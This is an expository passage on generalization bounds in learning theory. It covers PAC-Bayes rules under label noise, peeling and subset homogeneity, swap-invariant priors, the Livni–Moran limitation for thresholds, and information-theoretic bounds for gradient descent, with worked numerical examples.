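### How tight the complexity term is

Let A(h) be the smallest value of r + √(ln(1/π(B(h, r)))/n) over all radii r. This is the complexity part of the single-radius bound, up to constants. Li and Xu prove that for every sample and every prior, the largest A(h) in the class is at most twice the largest absolute gap. So if A(h) is large for some hypothesis, some hypothesis in the class has a large gap, though not necessarily the same one.

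The proof uses a radius large enough that the ball contains the whole class, which makes the logarithm zero. A radius equal to the largest difference between two gaps is enough, and that is at most twice the largest absolute gap. The result holds because the distance is itself defined by the gaps. It shows that an ideal, unobservable complexity is sharp in the worst case, but not how much is lost by replacing it with something computable.

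Li and Xu show by construction that the multiscale bound can be sharp. They take d equally likely examples, with d no larger than n, and one hypothesis for each subset, with a loss of 1 on the members of the subset and 0 elsewhere. Under a uniform prior, the largest gap and both complexity terms are on average of order √(d/n). In another construction, the multiscale term is much too large. A single example on which every hypothesis has zero loss has 99% of the probability, and the rest is spread over at least 8n rare examples. The largest gap averages between 0.009 and 0.02, but the multiscale term averages between 0.05 and 0.14. The single-radius term remains of the right order because its distance compares gaps directly rather than squared losses.

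The complexity term is not a lower bound on the gap of each hypothesis separately. Suppose there are two equally likely examples, the hypotheses are the four subsets of these examples, and the prior is uniform. The hypothesis for the empty set has zero loss on both examples, so its gap is zero on every sample. But if a sample of 1,000 contains one example 520 times and the other 480 times, its complexity term is 0.02, because the ball of radius zero around it excludes the two hypotheses with nonzero gaps, and a ball that includes them has a radius of 0.02. A large pointwise dimension is therefore not evidence that a hypothesis fails to generalize, although a small one is evidence that it does generalize.

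### PAC-Bayes learning rules under label noise

A valid bound for every posterior does not guarantee that a learner will pick a good one. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that chooses the posterior ρ to minimize

n·H( E_ρ R̂(h) ) + β·KL(ρ‖π),

among posteriors with a training error of at most 1/2. Here H(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q, and both terms are in bits. With β = 1, the sum is roughly the length of a message that describes the model and then lists its errors on the training labels. A larger β favors posteriors closer to the prior.

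Suppose some posterior with a divergence of at most 10 has risk L*, which is above zero because the labels are noisy or the class is imperfect. Zhu and colleagues ask how far the rule's risk stays above L* as the sample size n grows, and they define the worst case in two ways. For the uniform limiting error, they take the worst combination of prior and distribution at each n, then let n grow. For the per-instance limiting error, they fix the prior and distribution, let n grow, and then take the worst case over priors and distributions. The uniform error is always at least as large as the per-instance error, and for some learning problems the two differ widely. For example, the class of all classifiers on the whole numbers is learnable under every realizable distribution, but no single rate holds for all of them.

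For this rule and any fixed β, the two errors are equal. When β is at most 1, their common value is

1 − 2^(−H(L*)/β).

If L* is 10%, the limiting error is 28% for β = 1, 48% for β = 0.5 and 96% for β = 0.1. The formula is longer for β above 1. At β = 5 the limiting error is about 12%, and no fixed β brings it down to L*.

The upper bound in this result follows from the PAC-Bayes bound. The good posterior has an objective of about n·H(L*), so the rule never selects a posterior with a divergence much above n·H(L*)/β. In the worst case for β up to 1, the selected posterior fits the training labels perfectly. Seeger and Maurer's bound for zero training error then limits its risk to the value above as n grows. The convergence rate does not depend on the distribution, so the same limit applies to the uniform error.

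For the lower half, Zhu and colleagues construct an infinite list of hypotheses. One has 10% of the prior mass and a risk of 10%. The others have a higher risk, say 25%, and their prior weights fall off slightly faster than one over their position in the list. With 1,000 examples, a hypothesis with 25% risk makes no training errors with probability about 2⁻⁴¹⁵, so the first one to do so appears near position 2⁴¹⁵. Describing it takes about 432 bits. The good hypothesis takes about 3 bits, plus 469 for its errors, so for β = 1 the rule selects the one with no training errors. The same list works at every larger sample size, because there is always a 25%-risk hypothesis that makes no training errors and has a short enough description for the rule to select it. Fixing the distribution therefore does not help. In the regression example of Høgsgaard and colleagues, by contrast, the bad distribution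 had to change with n.

Letting β grow with the sample size n fixes this problem. The rule's risk approaches L* whenever β goes to infinity more slowly than n/log n, and β near √n gives the fastest guaranteed rate, about 1/√n. The proof of Catoni's bound supports the same choice, since the best λ there, which corresponds to n/β, is also of order √n. The rate depends on the divergence of the good posterior from the prior, so a learner needs more data to compete with posteriors farther from the prior, as in structural risk minimization. If β grows faster than n, the posterior stays close to the prior and the error can approach 1/2.

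In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025), Zhu and Srebro had already found these limits for a rule that picks a single hypothesis from a countable list. Averaging over a posterior therefore does not improve the worst case.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that setting β = 1 amounts to a form of Bayesian prediction that assumes each label is flipped with some unknown probability, estimates that probability from the data, and then applies Bayes' rule to the hypotheses. Any other β corresponds to adding a sample-size-dependent prior on the flip probability. Every fixed prior on the flip probability behaves like β = 1 in the limit. A full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the flip probability instead of estimating it, has the same lower bounds on its limiting error. It is not known whether it also has the same upper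 bounds, or whether a growing β makes it consistent.

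## When a hypothesis-dependent complexity gives a valid bound

The Occam bound, structural risk minimization and pointwise dimension each penalize hypotheses differently, and each penalty has its own proof. A general test would show whether other complexities, such as the length of a network's weight vector or the variance of its losses, could be used instead.

Let d(h) be a non-negative complexity for each hypothesis h, and let ψ(r, δ) be a bound that grows with the complexity r and with the confidence. The running example in this section is

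ψ(r, δ) = √( (r + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

which gives the Occam bound when d(h) = ln(1/p(h)). The goal is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

gap(h) ≤ ψ(d(h), δ).

### Subset homogeneity

Suppose first that d does not depend on the sample. Li and Xu call the deciding condition subset homogeneity. It requires that for every subset G of the class, fixed before the sample is drawn, with probability at least 1 − δ,

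sup over G of gap(h) ≤ sup over G of ψ(d(h), δ).

For each subset G, this is an ordinary uniform bound, with one number for all of G. The condition is demanding because the same function d must work for every subset.

The condition is necessary. If gap(h) ≤ ψ(d(h), δ) holds for every h in the class, it holds for every h in G, so no gap in G exceeds the largest value of ψ(d(h), δ) in G.

*Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory* (Xu and Zeevi, 2020; journal version 2025) proves the converse with a short argument known as peeling. The argument uses levels r₀, 2r₀, 4r₀ and so on up to R = 2ᴷ·r₀, where R is the largest complexity that matters. For each level r, the hypotheses with d(h) ≤ r form a fixed subset, so subset homogeneity bounds all their gaps by ψ(r, δ). We apply this to all K + 1 levels with failure probability δ/(K + 1) each, so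 by the union bound all the inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The levels divide the class into shells, within which the complexity varies by at most a factor of two. Take any hypothesis h with complexity between r₀ and R, and let r be the lowest level that is at least d(h). Then r is at most 2d(h), so gap(h) ≤ ψ(2d(h), δ/(K + 1)). A hypothesis with complexity below r₀ gets the bound for r₀. In one formula, for every h with d(h) ≤ R,

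gap(h) ≤ ψ( max{2d(h), r₀}, δ/(K + 1) ).

With 1,000 examples, the example bound exceeds 1 once the complexity reaches 2,000, so the 12 levels 1, 2, 4, …, 2,048 are enough. Dividing δ by 12 adds ln 12, or about 2.5, to the numerator. With a million examples there are 22 levels, which add 3.1. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of n, and the numerator depends on the logarithm of that number, so the added term is of order ln ln n.

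Doubling d usually loosens the bound more. For a hypothesis with complexity 20, the example bound is 0.107 at 95% confidence, and peeling raises it to 0.151. Xu and Zeevi also allow levels that grow by any factor above 1. A factor of 1.1 requires 81 levels but lowers the bound to 0.121.

This loss of confidence can occur. Suppose a class has two hypotheses, each of which violates its own bound with probability δ, but never on the same samples. Suppose also that the gap of the simpler hypothesis never exceeds the larger bound of the other. Then each hypothesis alone passes the test at level δ. The pair also passes, because only the more complex hypothesis can exceed the larger bound. But at least one of the two violates its own bound with probability 2δ.

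### What the equivalence establishes

Li and Xu describe subset homogeneity as necessary and sufficient for pointwise generalization, by which they mean that a bound built from d is valid exactly when the condition holds. A hypothesis can still have a small gap when its complexity is large. For example, setting d(h) = 2n for every hypothesis satisfies the condition for any class and any distribution, because the resulting bound is above 1, yet some of those hypotheses may have a gap of zero. Raising a valid complexity keeps it valid, so the condition rules out complexities that are too small but not ones that are needlessly large.

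The equivalence is also inexact, since a condition on d yields a bound in terms of 2d. Necessity is immediate, because a statement about all hypotheses also covers any subset of them. Sufficiency is the useful direction, and it follows by peeling, which turns uniform bounds for a dozen or so fixed sets into a separate, only slightly looser bound for every hypothesis.

Xu and Zeevi used peeling to improve an older method called localization. Their complexity r was the mean square of a hypothesis's excess loss, which is its loss minus the loss of the best hypothesis in the class. Hypotheses that behave almost like the best one have a small r, and ψ(r) bounds their gaps in excess loss. The older analysis in effect replaced ψ with the square-root curve √(r·r*), which meets ψ at the point r* where ψ(r*) = r*. The two curves have the same shape for classes with a few parameters, but ψ can grow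 more slowly for rich classes. Suppose, ignoring constants and δ, that ψ(r) = r^(1/4)/√n and n is one million. Then r* is 0.0001, and at r = 0.01 the square-root curve gives 0.001, about three times the value of ψ, 0.00032. Peeling uses ψ directly, and it also works when ψ grows faster than a square root.

### Complexities recomputed for each subset

Some of the best-known complexities in learning theory belong to sets of hypotheses, and turning them into a complexity for each hypothesis can go wrong. The Rademacher complexity of a set G measures how well G can fit random signs. Toss a fair coin for each training example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the largest value in G of the average of σᵢ times the loss on example i, and average the result over coin tosses and samples. Write Rad(G) for this number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every gap in G is at most

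2·Rad(G) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The formula gives correct bounds for both a single hypothesis and the memorizer's class. A set with a single hypothesis has a Rademacher complexity of zero, because there is no maximum to take and the random signs average to zero, so the formula reduces to Hoeffding's bound. The memorizer's class contains a hypothesis for every pattern of errors on the sample, so its Rademacher complexity is 1/2 and its bound is above 1.

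Suppose d(h) is the Rademacher complexity of the set containing only h. Every hypothesis then has complexity zero, and the supposed bound for all of them at once is 0.039 with 1,000 examples, but the memorizer's gap is 1. The definition passes the test on each single hypothesis but fails it on the whole class, where the largest d(h) is still zero. The valid bound for the whole class uses 1/2, the complexity recomputed for the larger set. Structural risk minimization avoids this error because the user fixes the list of classes in advance, and each hypothesis keeps the bound of its class in every subset.

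Pointwise dimension would fail in the same way if the prior could change with the subset, because a prior concentrated on h gives h a dimension of zero. It does not fail when one prior is used for the whole class. Li and Xu had to prove this for their multiscale bound because classical chaining theorems bound the gaps in a subset G with a prior that puts all its mass on G, but a prior on the whole class may give G no mass.

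Their solution is to move the mass of every hypothesis to its nearest neighbor in G. Take h in G and any hypothesis g within distance r of h. Since h is in G, the nearest neighbor of g in G is also within r of g, and therefore within 2r of h. All the mass in the ball of radius r around h thus ends up within 2r of h. For example, let the hypotheses be the numbers from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior, and G contain only 0, 0.5 and 1. After the move, these points have weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The ball of radius 0.1 around 0.5 had mass 0.2 under the original prior, and the ball of radius 0.2 has mass 0.5 under the new one. The original prior therefore gives a valid bound on every subset, but with twice the radius.

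### Why the shells must not move with the sample

The complexity d may depend on the unknown distribution, because the shells are then still fixed sets, even if nobody can compute them. If d depends on the sample, the set of hypotheses with d(h) ≤ r changes from sample to sample, so a condition on fixed subsets does not apply to it.

The memorizer shows that the missing step in the proof cannot be filled in. Given a sample, let d be 0 for the memorizer of that sample and 2n for every other classifier in the class. Under a uniform distribution of inputs, a classifier fixed in advance has probability zero of being the memorizer of the sample. With probability 1, then, any fixed, nonempty subset contains a hypothesis with complexity 2n, and the largest bound in the subset is above 1. So d passes the test on every fixed subset. But the memorizer's bound is 0.039, and its generalization gap is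 1. When d depends on the sample, subset homogeneity is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

Xu and Zeevi's proposition allows a sample-dependent complexity, provided one first proves the bound for the random sets themselves. That step fails in this example because the lowest set contains only the memorizer. Standard concentration inequalities do not help, since they require sets independent of the sample. There are three established ways to deal with this problem.

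### Hiding which half is the sample

The ghost sample from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof lets a complexity or prior depend on the data in a limited way. When each training example is paired with a ghost example, a complexity or prior is swap-invariant if it may depend on all n pairs but does not change when the two members of a pair trade places. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) uses an older name for such priors, "almost exchangeable", and traces it to work by Audibert in 2004.

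The proof works by flipping signs. Drawing two samples is equivalent to drawing n unordered pairs and then tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide which member is the training example. Fix the pairs, so that only the coins are random. A swap-invariant complexity does not depend on the coins, so its shells are now fixed sets and peeling applies. For one hypothesis, R̂′(h) − R̂(h), the average loss on the ghost sample minus the average loss on the training sample, is an average of n independent terms. Each term is the difference in loss within a pair, with a random sign. Its mean is zero, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it. With swap-invariant weights p(h), a union bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

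R̂′(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( 2·(ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

This holds for every set of pairs, so it also holds when the pairs are random.

Threshold classifiers show the benefit of letting the prior depend on both samples. No prior fixed in advance can give positive weight to every threshold on the real line. But a prior that depends on all 2,000 points in the two samples can put equal weight on 2,001 thresholds, one for each possible labeling of the points. Every other threshold labels the points the same way as one of these, so the same bound on the gap between training loss and ghost loss applies to it, which is 0.146 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the ghost sample, then bounds the gap between ghost loss and risk. Splitting δ equally between the two steps bounds the learner's total gap by 0.193, compared with 0.31 from the cruder ghost-sample inequality quoted earlier.

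A swap-invariant prior can depend on the 1,000 pairs but not on the coins, so at best it spreads its mass evenly over the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible memorizers. The penalty ln(1/p) is then 693, and the bound is 1.18. The conditional mutual information of Steinke and Zakynthinou uses the same idea. It measures how much information the learner's output gives about the coins once the pairs are known, and the memorizer determines all 1,000 coins.

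These complexities can depend on unobserved ghost examples. This does not matter for thresholds, because there are at most 2,001 labelings whatever the ghost sample contains. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* gives other cases in which the observed data are enough to calculate the penalty or a good upper bound on it.

Li and Xu prove the multiscale bound in another way, for a prior fixed before both samples. The average of R̂′(h) over ghost samples is R(h), so averaging the inequality over the ghost sample gives a bound on the gap. Their distance between hypotheses then compares losses on the training sample and under the distribution, instead of losses on the two samples. The averaging multiplies the complexity by √2 and adds a term of order 1/√n.

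### Replacing population quantities with empirical ones

The second way is to peel with a complexity that depends on the distribution, then replace it with something the user can compute. Xu and Zeevi do this with the mean square of the excess loss. Let v(h) be its true value and v̂(h) its value on the sample.

The shells are defined by v(h), so they are fixed. Suppose h lies in the shell between r/2 and r, which gives it the bound ψ(r, δ). Xu and Zeevi show that, with high probability, v and v̂ differ by at most r/4 throughout the shell if r is above a certain threshold. Since v(h) is more than r/2, v̂(h) is then more than r/4, so r is less than 4v̂(h). The bound is therefore at most ψ(4v̂(h), δ), which does not depend on the unknown mean square. The factor of 4 replaces the factor of 2 from peeling alone. Hypotheses below the threshold share one bound.

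The computable version leads to a learning rule. Xu and Zeevi use half of the data to estimate the lowest risk in the class. On the other half, they minimize the average loss plus a penalty that grows with the mean squared deviation of the losses from that estimate. The excess risk of this rule depends on the variance of the loss at the best hypothesis, which can be much smaller than the worst case. Plain empirical risk minimization cannot achieve this in general. Xu and Zeevi cite an example by Namkoong and Duchi in which that variance is zero and the best achievable excess risk is at most of order (ln n)/n, but the excess risk of empirical risk minimization shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

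The method works only where someone can prove the comparison between v and v̂. Li and Xu leave the corresponding comparison for neural network features as an open problem.

### Paying for a set chosen from the data

Sometimes we want a bound that covers the whole random set. Training a network produces a path of weights, and people often stop when a measure of progress looks good. A bound for every point on the path covers a stopping time chosen by looking at the data, while a guarantee for only the weights at step 10,000 does not. The path depends on the sample, so a uniform bound for a fixed set does not apply.

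Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, solve this by running the PAC-Bayes proof with sets in place of hypotheses. The prior π is now a distribution over sets, fixed before the sample, and the algorithm draws a set W from a posterior ρ_S. For a λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw, every gap in W is at most

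2·Rad_S(W) + ( ln( ρ_S(W)/π(W) ) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + 9λ/(8n),

where Rad_S(W) is the Rademacher complexity computed on the observed sample alone. The log-ratio is the charge for choosing the set after seeing the data. If the posterior equals the prior, the charge is zero. With 1,000 examples, 95% confidence and the best λ, the last two terms then add 0.116 to the complexity. A charge of 100 raises this to 0.68. A set containing only the memorizer has zero Rademacher complexity, but under a uniform distribution of inputs no prior fixed in advance puts positive mass on it for more than a negligible share of samples. Its charge is infinite.

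Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, find that nearly every bound in this literature is, up to constants, the square root of (complexity + information + ln(1/δ))/n. The complexity term describes the geometry of the path, for instance through covering numbers or fractal dimension, and the information term measures how strongly the path depends on the data. For the information term, some papers use the log-ratio above, and others use total mutual information, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which dependence between the sample and the path raises the probability of any joint event.

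The information term is hard to bound. Dupuis and colleagues bound it for Langevin dynamics, a continuous form of gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. If the loss changes at a bounded rate as the weights move, the largest gap up to time T, averaged over the noise, is at most of order √(T/n). Training four times as long doubles the bound, and more noise lowers it. Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound on the information term exists for stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the most commonly used optimizers.

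Stability offers a substitute. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster et al., 2019) bounds the generalization gaps in a data-dependent set by a form of Rademacher complexity plus a measure of how much the set changes with the sample. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends this approach to optimization paths. If replacing J training examples changes the relevant losses by at most Jβ on average, the bound balances this change against a complexity term of order 1/√J. Setting J = 1 recovers the classical bounds for stable algorithms, and J = n recovers the uniform bound for a fixed set.

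The best choice of J is β^(−2/3), which makes both terms of order β^(1/3). If β shrinks like 1/n, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/3). With a million examples, that is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for a fixed set, ignoring constants and the complexity of the path. The result also bounds only the expected value of the largest gap, so it lacks the 1 − δ confidence of the other bounds. Using it requires deriving a value of β for the algorithm.

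## What no prior fixed before the sample can certify

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every prior that does not depend on the sample, including priors chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. Even these priors cannot guarantee generalization for some easy problems. The standard example is the class of threshold classifiers on the whole numbers from 1 to N, where h_k labels every input up to k as −1 and every larger input as +1. This class has VC dimension 1 for every N.

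Suppose the labels come from some threshold and the learner returns any threshold that makes no errors on the sample. The returned threshold's risk can exceed ε only if the sample misses a stretch of inputs with probability ε just below or just above the true threshold. With n examples, the chance of this is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. Nineteen examples therefore guarantee a risk of at most 25% with 99% confidence, and 1,000 examples guarantee less than 0.4% with 95% confidence, whatever N is.

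A PAC-Bayes bound with a uniform prior depends on N. If the learner returns a single threshold, the KL divergence is about ln N, which is 44.4 for inputs stored as 64-bit numbers. With 1,000 examples, 95% confidence and no training errors, the square-root form then bounds the risk by 0.160, and Seeger and Maurer's form bounds it by 0.050. Both bounds are loose but informative. They become vacuous as N grows, and no prior prevents this for every distribution.

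### The theorem and its order of quantifiers

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove the following for thresholds on the whole numbers:

- For every sample size n, every learning rule that turns n examples into a posterior ρ_S, and every number K,
- there is a distribution D, with labels that some threshold fits perfectly, such that
- for every prior π that does not depend on the sample,
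- with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either KL(ρ_S‖π) > K or the posterior's risk is above 1/4.

Setting K = 2n makes the square-root bound vacuous. A rule that learns thresholds well has risk above 1/4 on at most 1% of samples, so its divergence must exceed K on at least 5% of samples. The theorem therefore excludes a bound that is informative on, say, 99% of samples under every distribution, though it does not exclude an informative bound on the samples where the divergence is at most K.

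The prior comes after the distribution in this list, so it may depend on both D and the learning rule. The learning rule must come before the distribution. If we fix the distribution of inputs first, and no single input is common, we can pick 99 thresholds that cut the inputs into pieces of about 1% each. A learner that chooses the best of these 99 always has a candidate with a risk of about 1% or less. With a uniform prior on the 99, the divergence is 4.6 and the bound on the gap is 0.077 for 1,000 examples, regardless of N. But designing this learner requires knowing the distribution, and under a different distribution all 99 thresholds may be poor.

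### Why knowing the distribution does not rescue the prior

There is a short proof for the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. For thresholds, this rule places the boundary halfway between the largest example labeled −1 and the smallest example labeled +1.

Let the possible inputs be the powers of ten from 10 to 10ᵐ, all equally likely, with the true threshold in the middle of the list. Halfway between 10ᵃ and 10ᵇ is always above 10ᵇ⁻¹. On these inputs, the boundary therefore always falls immediately below the smallest example labeled +1. Any given power of ten appears in the sample with probability at most n/m, so the rule returns any given labeling of the inputs with probability at most about n/m. A prior can give a weight above 2n/m to fewer than m/(2n) labelings, and the rule returns one of those with probability at most about 1/2.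 On about half of all samples or more, then,

KL(ρ_S‖π) ≥ ln( m/(2n) ).

With 1,000 examples and a trillion powers of ten, the right-hand side is 20, and it grows without limit as m does. The prior may depend on D in any way, but the rule's output varies with the sample over so many places that no prior can give them all substantial weight. The rule still predicts well because the places it might choose are all close together in probability.

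A posterior spread over many thresholds can avoid this. If the rule spreads its posterior evenly over the exponents between the two neighboring examples, its divergence from a uniform prior on the exponents is typically around ln n, whatever m is. But an adversary can then choose inputs whose exponents are powers of ten, and on those inputs at least 90% of the posterior again falls in the last gap.

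Livni and Moran show that an adversary has such a response to every learning rule. They color each group of n + 1 inputs according to how the rule behaves, to within a small rounding error, when n of the inputs are the sample and the remaining one is a test input. There are finitely many colors, so by Ramsey's theorem a large enough domain contains a large subset in which every group has the same color. Within this subset, the probability that the rule predicts +1 depends almost entirely on the labels and the order of the points, not on the distances between them. The hard distribution is uniform on this subset, with the true threshold in the middle.

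If the rule does better than guessing under that distribution, its probability of predicting +1 must change substantially along the ordered inputs. There are only n + 1 gaps between sample points, so the probability jumps by order 1/n at some example. Since only the order matters, moving this example anywhere between its neighbors moves the jump with it. Given the rest of the sample, all M positions that preserve the order and the labels are equally likely.

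The posterior therefore contains information about the position of that example. By drawing a number of classifiers from the posterior, averaging their predictions and running a binary search for the jump, we can locate the example with probability at least 1/2. The number of draws needed is of order (ln ln M)/(jump)². A prior that does not depend on the sample cannot favor the right position, so for most positions the same search on draws from the prior succeeds with probability of order 1/M. The divergence for several independent draws is the divergence for one draw times their number, so a single draw must have a divergence of order

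(jump)² · ln M / ln ln M.

This grows without limit as N, and with it M, goes to infinity. The argument adapts earlier work by Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran on learning with differential privacy. The newer proof is harder because a single bad sample is enough to violate a privacy guarantee, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound fails only if bad samples have substantial probability.

### How far the theorem reaches

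Because the proof uses Ramsey's theorem, it works for n examples only when the domain size N exceeds a tower of exponentials about n levels high. The number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to log* N, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of N to reach 1 or less. The value of log* N is 5 for both N = 2⁶⁴ and N = 10⁸⁰.

Livni and Moran call this mild dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. It leaves open whether a PAC-Bayes bound could certify some threshold learner from about log* N examples. They suggest borrowing from private learning, where Kaplan and coauthors found a threshold learner that needs roughly (log* N)² examples. The theorem therefore shows that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot explain why the sample size is independent of N, but it does not rule out useful bounds for numbers that fit in a computer.

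The theorem also applies only to the divergence of the posterior that the rule produces. By contrast, the Glivenko–Cantelli proof, which gave a bound of 0.074 for all thresholds at once, in effect rounds the learner's threshold to a nearby percentile of D before applying the complexity penalty. A learning rule could not do this rounding because it depends on D, but the final bound can be used without knowing the percentiles.

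### A prior that depends on unobserved points

Another way to remove the dependence on N is to relax the condition on the prior. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* does this with a swap-invariant prior, which may depend on the sample and a ghost sample together but not on which point of each pair the learner observed.

One learning rule for thresholds returns the smallest threshold among those with the fewest training errors. Suppose there are three pairs of inputs, {2, 9}, {4, 7} and {5, 12}, and the correct label is −1 up to 5 and +1 from 7 upward. The learner sees one input from each pair, which gives eight possible samples. If every example is labeled correctly, the rule returns the largest input labeled −1, or 0 if the sample contains none. It returns 5 for four of the samples, 4 for two, 2 for one and 0 for one. The prior gives weight 1/4 to each of these four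 thresholds, so the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39, for every sample, and it would be the same if all the inputs were multiplied by a billion.

With 1,000 pairs, the 2,000 points have at most 2,001 threshold labelings, so the divergence is at most 7.6 for every N. For a class of VC dimension d, the paper's general bound is d·ln(2n). This bound requires an empirical risk minimizer that breaks ties consistently, meaning that its output stays the same if we relabel the training points to agree with that output or add points that agree with it. Different outputs then label the 2n points differently, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of labelings.

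Nearest neighbor lacks this property, because a new point near the boundary can move the midpoint. But when a threshold fits the labels perfectly, its boundary depends on only two examples, one on each side. The 1,000 pairs allow at most about a million such combinations, so a uniform prior over the resulting thresholds gives a divergence of at most 13.8. The same rule has an unbounded divergence from every prior that depends only on the distribution.

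For the rule that returns the smallest threshold, the swap-invariant bound in the previous section limits the gap to 0.193. The paper's theorem has larger constants but a better rate under label noise. If noise flips 10% of the labels, the training error stays near 10%, and ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds shrink only as √(KL/n). The theorem instead bounds the average gap by a term of order (ln n)/n, which is 0.0044 for 100,000 examples. A high-probability version adds a term of order 1/√n, and at 95% confidence this term alone makes the bound vacuous for 1,000 examples.

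With this approach, a user never sees the ghost points and so can only replace the true divergence with the worst-case count, which is the same for every threshold. This gives a uniform bound, like those of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, that does not favor some hypotheses over others. Mixing swap-invariant priors makes it possible to favor some classes over others again. For classes Hₖ of VC dimension dₖ with weights w(k), the penalty is at most dₖ·ln(2n) + ln(1/w(k)), much as in structural risk minimization.

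### One prior for all distributions, or one for each

A prior that does not use the sample can be fixed for all distributions or chosen separately for each one, and the divergence can differ greatly between the two cases. Suppose only the inputs k and k + 1 occur, each half the time, and the true threshold is k. Any other threshold has a risk of 1/2, so a successful learner must return h_k. A prior fixed without knowing k gives at least one of the possible thresholds a weight of about 1/N or less, so the divergence for that threshold is at least about ln N. A prior chosen for this distribution can put all its weight on h_k, making the divergence zero.

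In *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023) work out which classes each kind of prior can handle when some hypothesis fits the data perfectly. They call a learning rule KL-stable if, with probability approaching 1, its KL divergence from the prior grows more slowly than n. The bound on the divergence and the bound on the probability of exceeding it must be the same for all distributions, even if the prior depends on the distribution.

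Both answers involve differential privacy, which requires that replacing one training example barely changes the distribution of the output. Pure differential privacy limits the factor by which the probability of any event can change, and approximate differential privacy also allows a negligible additive change. A class has a KL-stable learner with one prior for all distributions if and only if it has a learner with pure differential privacy, and it has a KL-stable learner whose prior may depend on the distribution if and only if it has a learner with approximate differential privacy. These equivalences are between classes, so the private learner and the KL-stable learner may be different algorithms.

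If a class is learnable with pure differential privacy, there is a single prior and a polynomial q such that, for every sample of size n that the class can fit, the prior gives at least 1/q(n) of its mass to classifiers that fit the sample. The learner in the proof draws classifiers from this prior until one fits the whole sample. Its posterior is the prior restricted to the classifiers that fit, so the divergence is at most ln q(n). If q(n) = n², for example, the divergence is at most 13.8 for 1,000 examples. So if any learner for a class has a divergence that grows more slowly than n, some learner for it has a divergence that grows only logarithmically.

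When each distribution may have its own prior, the Littlestone dimension is the deciding quantity. It is defined by a game in which an adversary presents inputs, the learner predicts each label, and the adversary then reveals the correct one. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force while some hypothesis in the class still agrees with all the revealed labels. It is at least the VC dimension, since the adversary can present the points of a shattered set and contradict every prediction.

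For thresholds, the adversary keeps presenting the middle of the remaining range, so each mistake rules out only about half of the candidates. With a million inputs, it can force 19 mistakes. On all the whole numbers, it can force any number of mistakes it chooses in advance, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although no adversary can force infinitely many in a single game. Moran and colleagues report that a class has a KL-stable learner with a prior for each distribution if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This agrees with Livni and Moran's result for thresholds.

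Some classes have a good prior for each distribution but no single prior that works for every distribution. One example uses a p × p grid of points for each prime number p, with arithmetic modulo p. Each hypothesis marks the points of one line y = ax + b in one of these grids. Two marked points determine the line, so a learner that predicts "unmarked" until it has found two marked points makes at most two mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is therefore at most 2.

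Each line defines a distribution that spreads half its probability evenly over the line's points and half evenly over the whole grid. A classifier with risk at most 1/8 must mark at least three quarters of the line but not much more than a quarter of the grid. By Chebyshev's inequality, one classifier can do this for only about one in p lines. So for any prior fixed in advance, some line's accurate classifiers have total weight of about 1/p or less, and an accurate posterior for that line has a divergence from the prior that grows like ln p. A prior chosen for one of these distributions can put all its weight on the true line, which a learner can return as soon as it has seen two marked points.

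### Gradient descent in convex optimization

Swap-invariant priors succeed for every class of finite VC dimension, but they fail for some problems outside classification. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies convex losses that change at a bounded rate as the weights move within a ball. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps that lower the empirical risk. With suitable settings, stability arguments bound its average gap by order 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

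In their construction, each example is a string of fair coin tosses, one for each of about 1.5n²·2ⁿ coordinates. A coordinate is zero in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 1.5n² coordinates are all-zero. One term of the loss keeps a weight close to zero only if some training example has a 1 in that coordinate. A second term pushes the largest weight down while it is at or above zero. A third, much weaker term pushes the weights on coordinates that are not all-zero slightly below zero, so the second term acts on the all-zero coordinates one after another. Gradient descent therefore moves each weight on an all-zero coordinate by a full step, while the other weights stay much closer to zero.

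The final weights therefore reveal which coordinates were zero throughout the sample. A training example is zero on all of these coordinates and its ghost almost certainly is not, so the weights are enough to tell the two apart in nearly all n pairs. A swap-invariant prior may not use this information, and with 1,000 examples the divergence is close to 693, about the same as for the memorizer. Yet the memorizer's gap is 1, while gradient descent ends within a distance of order 1/√n from zero and has a gap of the same order. The divergence measures how much the output reveals about the sample, including details that have almost no effect on the loss.

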